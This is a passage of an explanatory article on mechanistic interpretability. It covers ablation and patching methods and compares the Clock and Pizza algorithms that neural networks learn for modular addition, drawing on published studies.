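# Choosing between two mechanistic explanations of the same neural network behaviour

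## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training. Engineers choose the training procedure and data, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network follows, so it can perform a task well without its designers being able to explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by examining the network's internal computations. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute.

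Research groups sometimes publish different explanations of the same behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about one mechanism, and a third that found both partly correct. Choosing between conflicting explanations requires some understanding of what a mechanistic explanation claims and what the usual experiments can establish about it.

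### Inside a network

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output, so they change with the input. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Neurons come in layers, and a small stack of such layers is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

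Most language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides MLPs, a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier position and brings over a mixture in those proportions. Every head and MLP adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, from which later parts take their input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this total as the sum of the input and the components' outputs. Because the total is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributes.

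The network finally converts the total into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. Many experiments track the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when several measures disagree. Probabilities are harder to interpret because a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit can raise that answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

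### "These parts matter" and "these parts compute this"

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split a full explanation into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is the circuit, and the "what" is the algorithm it runs, together with a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. In their example of an image network that recognises rectangles, some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles.

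If a researcher removes one of those modules and the network stops recognising rectangles, the module evidently matters for that task, but it may not detect right angles. Removing a module that only sharpened the image's contrast could cause the same failure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing the activations at one layer makes a language model refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that interventions there change refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, because interventions elsewhere might have the same effect.

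### Ablation, and a unit that always outputs 5

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on some other input.

The choice of ablation method can reverse the conclusion. For example, a network might compute x + h − 5, where x is the input and h is a unit that always outputs 5, so the network's output is always x. Zero ablation changes the output to x − 5, which makes the unit look important. Mean ablation replaces the unit's value with 5, so the output stays the same and the unit looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the same result as mean ablation here, because the unit outputs 5 on every input. Both results are correct, because the rest of the network depends on receiving a 5, but the unit carries no information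 about x. An explanation of how the network processes its input can leave h out or combine it with the constant.

Real networks contain units that behave somewhat like this. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in a language model and suggested that later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in offset. Mean ablation is not a safe default either. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in image-recognition networks, cumulatively ablating units to zero did significantly less damage than ablating them to their mean.

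Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an inserted value can do damage. It can delete information that the network needed, or it can "spoof" later components by feeding them a value that points to a different input or clashes with everything else they receive. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant that does the least damage (in the example above, 5). This constant carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum cannot come from lost information. They tested this on a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this argument, most of the damage that the standard methods count as importance comes from spoofing rather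 than lost information.

### Patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each component shows where the landmark's identity affects the answer. The experiment cannot detect components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as being in English or stating a fact about a place, because their activations are much the same on both prompts.

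The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks without the right value. Inserting the original activations into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance the network loses when researchers ablate the component, and sufficiency as the share that remains when they ablate everything else. They add that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

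### Two units that do the same job

Suppose a network has two units, h1 and h2, that each copy the input, which is 1, 2 or 3. The network outputs the larger of the two, max(h1, h2). Setting either unit to zero leaves the output unchanged because the other still equals the input, but setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Each unit is therefore sufficient alone, and the network needs at least one of them. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would find that each has a necessity of zero, and might wrongly conclude that neither takes part in the computation.

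Mean ablation gives a different result on the same network. The average of h1 is 2, so replacing h1 with its mean leaves the answers for 2 and 3 as they were but changes the answer for 1 to 2. All the information is still in h2, but the comparison selects the inserted 2, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

This kind of redundancy often complicates work on language models. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the answer to the output of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda show that whether a patch exposes redundant parts depends on whether it breaks or restores them. If either of two parts is enough for the behaviour, breaking them one at a time reveals neither, but restoring them one at a time reveals both. The reverse is true if the network needs both parts together.

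The pair of units also shows why researchers ask more of a circuit than faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated measure. The circuits {h1} and {h2} are both perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the network should still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. The circuit {h1} fails this test because, without h1, it outputs 0 while the full network still answers correctly through h2.

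Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing irrelevant, and whether a circuit passes here depends on the exact definition. Lan and colleagues require that removing any single component make the circuit worse, so {h1} passes and {h1, h2} fails. Wang and colleagues require only that each component make a difference once some set of other components is removed. By that standard {h1, h2} passes, because h1 becomes indispensable once h2 is removed. The two definitions therefore disagree about the full pair, which completeness favours, even though the network's workings are fully known.

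### Formulas and variance

Some explanations take the form of a formula for the network's activations or logits. The usual test is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the mean.

A formula that explains most of an activation's variance can still miss the part that affects the output. Suppose an activation equals 10a + b, where a and b are independent and have equal variance. The formula 10a then explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99%. But if a later layer subtracts 10a, the output depends only on b, which the formula omits.

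### Why matching outputs cannot settle the mechanism

Different algorithms can compute the same function. Exclusive-or takes two binary inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then output 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "a without b" and "b without a", then output 1 when either is true. The two methods agree on all four possible inputs, so even a perfect score on all four is no evidence that the network uses one method rather than the other.

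The two methods differ in their intermediate values. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same intermediate values in the or/and method, where "or" is true and "and" is false for both. In the "without" method, the two intermediate values swap. So a researcher can run the network on (1, 0) and overwrite the unit that supposedly holds "a without b" with its activation on (0, 1). If the or/and method is right, the unit's old and new values are equal and the output stays at 1. If the "without" method is right, "a without b" drops to 0 while "b without a" is still 0, so the output flips to 0. The flip is a discriminating prediction, a measurable result that only one of the explanations predicts. Joshi and colleagues compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one plain, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

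Finding a test that separates two explanations can be hard. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or perfectly, and searched it exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced the outputs without error, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network to check whether groups of neurons responded as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations satisfy the same criteria equally well. If a test checks only whether an algorithm fits somewhere in the network, both rivals can pass. The patch described above is a better test because both explanations make a claim about the same unit.

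### Toy tasks as testbeds

An exhaustive search of that kind is possible only because the network is so small. Six hidden neurons have 64 subsets, while the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43, even without counting the connections between them. Much of the work on rival explanations has therefore used toy tasks, which are small and fully specified. A standard one is addition modulo a prime, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by that prime. For the prime 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher can test the network on all of them, so a faithfulness score covers the whole task and has no sampling error.

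The mathematics of such a task is also known in advance, so researchers can write the candidate algorithms as formulas and derive what each one requires of the activations and logits. These derivations give predictions that distinguish the candidates. The networks take little compute to train, so a group can train hundreds that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights, and check whether an explanation describes what networks generally learn on the task or only what one of them happened to learn. The group can also vary the network's design to see whether the mechanism changes.

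Language models lack almost all of the features that make explanations of toy networks easier to test. Nobody can list all of a language model's possible inputs, so researchers choose a set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to that set. Most of what a language model does has no formula for the right answer from which researchers could derive rival algorithms. A toy network learns a single task, but the neurons of a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, so ablating one disturbs behaviours that the experimenter was not studying. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, as Barez and colleagues note, but much of the behaviour that people care about spans many tokens. Retraining a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so a claim about it usually rests on a single trained network.

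Non-identifiability does seem to carry over from toy networks to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the alternative circuits it found and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable. In a toy network, researchers could help settle such a disagreement by enumerating the circuits and comparing them on every input, but in models the size of Pythia they have to sample both the circuits and the inputs.

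## Modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza algorithms

Researchers have closely studied two rival explanations of how neural networks add modulo a prime. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found a procedure that later papers call the Clock algorithm. The same year, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, reported that many networks of nearly the same design use a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm. This result is evidence against universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Networks of both kinds can answer every input correctly, so telling them apart requires examining their internals or the exact size of their logits.

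### Numbers on a circle

Both algorithms begin in the same way. The network stores a list of weights for each number, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings lie on a circle when viewed in the right two dimensions. The number a sits at angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so w is 30 degrees. A trained network usually has several circles with different values of k, computes logits from each, and adds them.

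The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, much as a person adds three hours to ten o'clock and gets one o'clock. The network has the coordinates but not the angles, so it relies on two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b). For each candidate answer c, the network multiplies them by the coordinates of c and adds the two products, which gives

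Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The hard part is multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because the proportions in which it mixes positions depend on the tokens.

The Pizza algorithm does without this multiplication. It averages the two points, and their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

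The bracket on the right is a direction that depends only on the sum of a and b. The cosine in front depends only on their difference, and it sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre and on which side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The lines for the p possible sums divide the disc into 2p slices, with two opposite slices for each answer, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name.

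To find out which line the midpoint is on, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Opposite directions then coincide, since 120 degrees and 300 degrees both become 240 degrees. Absolute values are enough to do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t and never differs from it by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly its distance from the centre times cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation along axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. A ReLU neuron, the kind that turns negative sums into zero, passes on one side of an absolute value, so two of them can build a whole one. Multiplying by the coordinates of c as before gives

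Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The formulas differ only in the factor in front. On a 12-hour clock face, the following pairs all add up to 8:

| Pair | Midpoint: distance from centre and angle | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 1, at 120° | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (3, 5) | 0.87, at 120° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| (9, 11) | 0.87, at 300° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
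| (1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on the pair (1, 7). The two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and all twelve logits are 0. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint even though their sums are 10 and 0. With a prime modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, and for the modulus 59 the factor can still fall to 0.027. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

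The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is hard to avoid in a network that adds the two embeddings before applying any nonlinear function. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the sines and cosines of two angles x and y, with the same coefficients for both angles, equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y. Each neuron in such a network receives an input of this form. Zhong and colleagues therefore identify the Pizza algorithm by its logit pattern rather than by a particular set of neurons.

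### Telling two trained networks apart

Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. They trained each network on 80% of these and kept only the networks that answered all the rest correctly. Their two main examples are one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention, so its heads combine the two numbers in fixed proportions and cannot multiply one by the other. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A learned the Pizza algorithm and Model B learned the Clock, although one sentence in the paper swaps them.

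One way to tell the two algorithms apart is to compare the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, which measure how it responds to small changes in each. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the same change to either has the same effect, so the two gradients are identical. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so its sensitivity to a depends on b. Differentiating the Clock's formula gives a gradient at angle w(c − b) for a and at angle w(c − a) for b. Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs (a, b).

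Zhong and colleagues call the average of this cosine "gradient symmetricity" and estimated it from 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score fits the Pizza algorithm and rules out the Clock. Model B clearly does more than add its inputs, but its score is well above the 0 an exact Clock would have.

The paper's other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. According to the Clock formula, this logit is the same for every pair of inputs, while according to the Pizza formula it is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on the difference between the inputs. The measure is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. An exact Pizza scores 0 because pairs with the same difference have equal correct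 logits. The score is undefined for an exact Clock because its correct logits do not vary, which makes the ratio 0/0. In a real Clock network, the measure picks up leftover variation, most of which is unrelated to the difference.

Model A had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give a typical range of 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks. When the two measures conflict, they treat distance irrelevance as decisive for identifying the Pizza and use gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock.

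Unlike both of these measures, circle isolation changes the network. Zhong and colleagues kept only the two embedding dimensions of one circle and reran the network. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of inputs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected under the Pizza algorithm when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. With its six largest dimensions, which hold three circles, Model A reached 91.4%, while Model B reached 100% with its own six largest.

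With a single circle isolated, Model B's correct logits varied with the sum a + b, although they are constant under the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network computes the sum of the angles almost perfectly but reads the answer off imperfectly when only one circle remains.

Isolating each circle also let the researchers test both formulas on Model A, using the logits for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance on the three circles, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%.

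### Moving between the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with designs between those of Model A and Model B to test what determines which algorithm a network learns. They replaced each attention pattern with a mixture, α times the learned pattern plus (1 − α) times a constant one. An attention rate α of 0 gives Model A's design, and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. They drew α at random for each one-layer transformer, first with the width (the length of each embedding) fixed at 128 and then with random widths between 32 and 512. They report what share of the networks had each outcome, but not how many networks they trained. The whole project took 226 GPU-days.

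The networks with circular embeddings mostly learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high rates, with a sharp switch in between. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention much less, which still contributes a single number for each pair of positions.

Architecture does not determine the algorithm, though. Among the first few networks trained with a width of 1,024 and fully ordinary attention, one was a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like logit pattern appeared early in training, then gradually disappeared. "The Clock and the Pizza" also suggests that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Identifying a network's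 algorithm therefore requires measuring the finished network, even if its design is known or it was studied halfway through training.

The clean switch also covers only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% had embeddings close enough to circles to count as circular, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. A test that can only return "Clock" or "Pizza" would have mislabeled them.

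### How much variance the wrong formula explains

The Clock formula explained 75% of the variance in Model A even though it is the wrong explanation. Nearly all of that fit follows from trigonometry. Let u = w(a − b)/2 and v = w(a + b − c). An ideal Pizza logit is |cos u| cos v, and the Clock formula is cos v. For any fixed a and b, v takes p evenly spaced values as c ranges over all possible answers, so u and v are independent and both formulas average 0.

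The share of variance that the best multiple of the Clock formula explains is the squared correlation between the two:

(mean of |cos u| cos² v)² / [(mean of cos² u cos² v) × (mean of cos² v)]

Over a full circle, the mean of cos² is 1/2 and the mean of |cos| is 2/π. The numerator is therefore (2/π × 1/2)² = 1/π², and the denominator is (1/2 × 1/2) × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 8/π², about 81%. Correlation is symmetric, so the Pizza formula also explains 81% of the variance in ideal Clock logits. Zhong and colleagues rescaled both the logits and the formula to a variance of 1 instead of fitting the best multiple, which lowers the figure for ideal logits only to 80%.

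A research group that tried only the Clock formula on Model A could have reported that it explained three quarters of the variance in the logits and attributed the rest to noise. That fit becomes informative when compared with the fit of the Pizza formula, which explains 99% of the variance in the same logits.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) encountered the same overlap in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, while studying how a network's learning rule affects what it learns. A learning rule is the method that works out each neuron's share of the error and turns it into weight changes. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. Thirteen rules produced networks that generalised to unseen pairs, and all thirteen seemed to lead to the same Clock-type computation, but to support that claim the researchers had to rule out the Pizza algorithm.

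They first computed two synthetic tables of logits, one from the Clock formula and one from the Pizza formula. Each formula explained 0.81 of the variance in the other's table, as the derivation above predicts, so they concluded that explained variance alone could not distinguish the two. They then fitted the Clock terms to a table, added the Pizza terms, and measured how much the fit improved. On synthetic Pizza logits the improvement was 0.19, which is all the variance the Clock terms leave unexplained. Extra terms improve any regression slightly, so they ran the same procedure on noise and got an improvement of 0.001. In the trained networks the improvement was at most 0.0012 for every seed of every rule, about the same as for noise. Distance irrelevance was 0.976 to 0.990, which was consistent with this result.

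This is strong evidence against the Pizza in these networks, but the evidence for the Clock is more mixed. The Clock's terms explained 0.57 of the logit variance under the standard learning rule and 0.42 under one of the modified rules. The unexplained part was only weakly similar between networks with different starting weights (a correlation of 0.235), which Sager and colleagues take as little sign that the networks share a second computation.

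A test on five seeds for each of these two rules gives the Clock better support. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 possible input frequencies, each corresponding to one value of k, by how strongly the first layer's weights use them. Under the standard rule, keeping only the top eight preserved 97% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 58% for eight random ones. Removing the top eight left 6% accuracy, compared with 44% after removing eight random ones. The fitted Clock terms explain about half of the variance, yet they gave the right answer for every unseen pair without the rest of the logits. In the earlier case, by contrast, a formula explained 99% of an activation but missed the part that mattered.

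The networks that Sager and colleagues trained receive the two numbers side by side and have separate weights for each, whereas Model A adds the numbers' embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues tried side-by-side inputs in a simple network, distance irrelevance was very high and circles were rarer. The Pizza may therefore have been unlikely under any learning rule in Sager and colleagues' networks, and their study does not show whether changing the rule could switch a network like Model A from one algorithm to the other.

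The learning rule did change how many neurons carried the computation. Under the standard rule, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer did so, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the number rose to about 254, and accuracy was only about two percentage points lower. In networks with 2,048 neurons in that layer, they removed as many as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%. This left 33 to 98 neurons under the standard rule and 138 to 229 with equal signals. The size of the smallest circuit that a researcher can extract for a given algorithm therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, so two groups could report circuits of very different sizes and still agree about the computation.

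### Inside the MLP of a Pizza network

Both formulas describe the network's output. In a Pizza network, the MLP has to turn the midpoint into a point at twice the angle, and most of the evidence that it does so came from feeding it every input and checking the output. For one network, Zhong and colleagues also listed the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one circle and showed that the neurons' combined output closely follows a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. This confirms the doubling, but it is still unexplained why those particular weights produce it.

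*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this by how the weights vary from neuron to neuron. The paper studies one-layer transformers with constant attention and 512 MLP neurons, again with modulus 59. Most neurons respond almost entirely to one circle and send their output to the same circle. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. It responds most when the midpoint lies in that direction, and its output pushes the logits towards the answer at angle 2φ. The preferred angles of the neurons that share a circle are spread all the way round it.

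These three facts are enough to double the angle. Suppose the midpoint is at angle θ. Each neuron responds with strength cos(θ − φ) if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so only the neurons within 90 degrees of θ are active, and those nearest to θ respond most. They push towards angles on both sides of 2θ, and the sideways parts cancel, so the combined push is towards 2θ. If the midpoint is instead at θ + 180 degrees, the other half of the neurons is active, but their combined push is also towards 2θ.

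With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − wc), taken over the full circle.

Since 2θ equals w(a + b), give or take a full turn, the right-hand side is the Clock formula times 2/3. Multiplying it by the midpoint's distance from the centre adds the Pizza factor. The real network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve, with each neuron contributing a thin rectangle.

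Yip and colleagues tested this account in two ways. They ran the full calculation for their main network and found that the strips approximated the integral with an error of 3% to 5%, depending on the circle. They also used the explanation to derive a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, an example of a compact proof. This limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, and they say they do not fully understand how the strips' errors cancel. Treating the integral as zero would give an error of 100%, so a limit below that still shows that the explanation constrains what the MLP can output.

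The pattern also held in many other networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds, which also changed the split between training and test pairs. In 100 of them, each neuron took its input from the same circle it sent its output to. In 78 of those 100, the output angle was close to twice the input angle on every circle. Across the 100 networks, the error in the integral was below 10% for 82% of the circles.

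### When the Clock formula fits a Pizza network better

Yip and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the full logits of their main network. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance and the Clock formula explained 98%. The wrong formula fit better, even though the network's attention was constant and they had just shown that its MLP works as the Pizza algorithm requires.

They traced the reversal to the ReLU function, which equals half of its input plus half of the input's absolute value. The absolute-value half does the Pizza computation. As expected, the Pizza formula explains the logits from this half alone better than the Clock formula does (0.99 against 0.85). The linear half contributes nothing to the integral, but most neurons also respond weakly to a second circle on which the numbers are spaced twice as far apart. Through the linear half, this weak response adds a term proportional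 to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits.

The added term is largest where the Pizza is weakest. For opposite points such as 1 and 7 on the clock face, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the term raises the correct answer's logit. For two equal inputs it is 1, and the term lowers the logit a little. The total logit for one circle is then

[|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − D cos(w(a − b))] × cos(w(a + b − c)),

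where D is the strength of the correction. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 1/3. The correct answer's logit becomes 0.33 for the pair (1, 7) and 0.70 for (3, 5), where the plain Pizza gives 0 and 0.87. Repeating the variance calculation with this bracket shows that the Clock formula now explains 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 89%, close to the values that Yip and colleagues measured. A modest correction is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, because it flattens the factor that distinguishes the two formulas.

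Zhong and colleagues had found the same term earlier. They noticed that each main circle in Model A has an accompanying circle with twice the spacing, and their formula for its contribution is exactly −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). Removing the accompanying circles from the finished network reduced its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, so they concluded that these circles play no significant role in the final predictions. That is right about accuracy, but a change can alter the logits a great deal while barely affecting which answer has the highest one. Removing these circles would also explain why the Pizza formula did so much better than the Clock formula on Model A, since isolating one circle at a time had removed its companion.

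Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity are more reliable evidence than explained variance. In the corrected formula, the correct answer's logit still depends only on the difference between the inputs, so its distance irrelevance is 0, as for the plain Pizza. The network still adds the two embeddings first, so its gradients remain symmetric. Both measures test for a specific consequence of adding the embeddings, whereas explained variance averages over all the ways a formula can be right or wrong. Even so, the corrected logits lie between the Clock and Pizza formulas, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, arguing that the two are one algorithm.

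## Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

Two 2025 papers by largely the same team argue that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. The earlier one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The later one compares the shapes that groups of neurons trace out.

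### Adding by remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us replace one addition with a large modulus by several additions with small ones. Take 8 + 11 modulo 15, where 15 = 3 × 5. Modulo 3, both numbers leave a remainder of 2, so their sum leaves 1, and the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. Modulo 5, they leave 3 and 1, so their sum leaves 4, and the answer must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number is on every list as long as no two of the small moduli share a factor. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

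A neuron that responds to its input as a cosine wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 66 and frequency 11 (the frequency is the whole number k that sets the spacing on a circle), the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly, but its values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. It contains any starting number and the numbers reached from it by taking some steps of a fixed size, here 6, in both directions.

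One frequency is not enough to identify the correct answer, because the answer's neighbours in the approximate coset score almost as high. Different frequencies have different step sizes and therefore different near-ties, so only the correct answer scores high on every frequency. In McCracken and colleagues' model of the output, the score of a candidate c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the frequencies that the network uses, which is the Clock formula summed over several circles.

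They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are chosen at random, about ln p of them, where p is the modulus, give a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least 16% of its own value. For modulus 91 that is 4.5, close to the number they found in trained networks. The derivation is approximate because it weights all frequencies equally and replaces cosines with parabolas, but the count grew roughly logarithmically in MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli up to 4,013.

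MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception because they learn every possible frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all 11 in a network trained modulo 23. With all 11, the cosines sum to 11 for the correct answer and to −1/2 for every other answer. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

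### Making the neurons look alike

McCracken and colleagues describe the input to a typical neuron as cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)), the sum of two waves of the same frequency, where s and t are shifts specific to that neuron. Neurons of different frequencies look different when plotted against a in numerical order, but reordering the inputs removes the difference. For example, with modulus 59 and frequency 15, 4 × 15 = 60, which is 1 more than 59, so plotting the neuron against 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on turns the jagged curve into a single smooth wave. The team did this to one neuron each from Model A, Model B (the Pizza and Clock examples of Zhong and colleagues) and an MLP, and the three curves had the same form.

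To test the description at scale, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), using ten seeds for each combination. They then replaced the neurons with their fitted waves, and a combination passed only if all ten networks still answered everything correctly. Most combinations passed. Separate waves in a and b were enough at every depth in MLPs, but only in the first layer of transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b.

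The results on cosets are less clear. If networks imitate the theorem, they might more often learn frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, since these give exact cosets. Across 100,000 seeds, MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13) learned all frequencies about equally often, as did MLPs trained modulo 89, which is prime. In another 5,000 networks, trained modulo 66, the frequencies with exact cosets were more common. McCracken and colleagues count the first result as evidence that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli, and the second as evidence that they approximate the theorem. Neither result tests the account if both outcomes would have supported it.

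The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. In the example with modulus 67, the wave is positive at 0 and for 16 steps on either side, so the approximate coset that activates the neuron contains 33 of the 67 numbers. The proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets assumes only that they respond as waves, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the definition. The experiments therefore support the claim that neurons respond as waves, which the Clock and the Pizza already shared, but they could not have shown that one was right and the other wrong.

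### Comparing the shapes of neuron groups

The later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a testable claim. It groups all the neurons that share a frequency and treats their inputs as the coordinates of a point. Each of the 3,481 pairs (a, b) modulo 59 gives one point, and together the points form a shape.

The shifts s and t determine which shape it is. If they are equal in every neuron, a trigonometric identity gives

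cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − s)) = cos(ws) × (cos wa + cos wb) + sin(ws) × (sin wa + sin wb).

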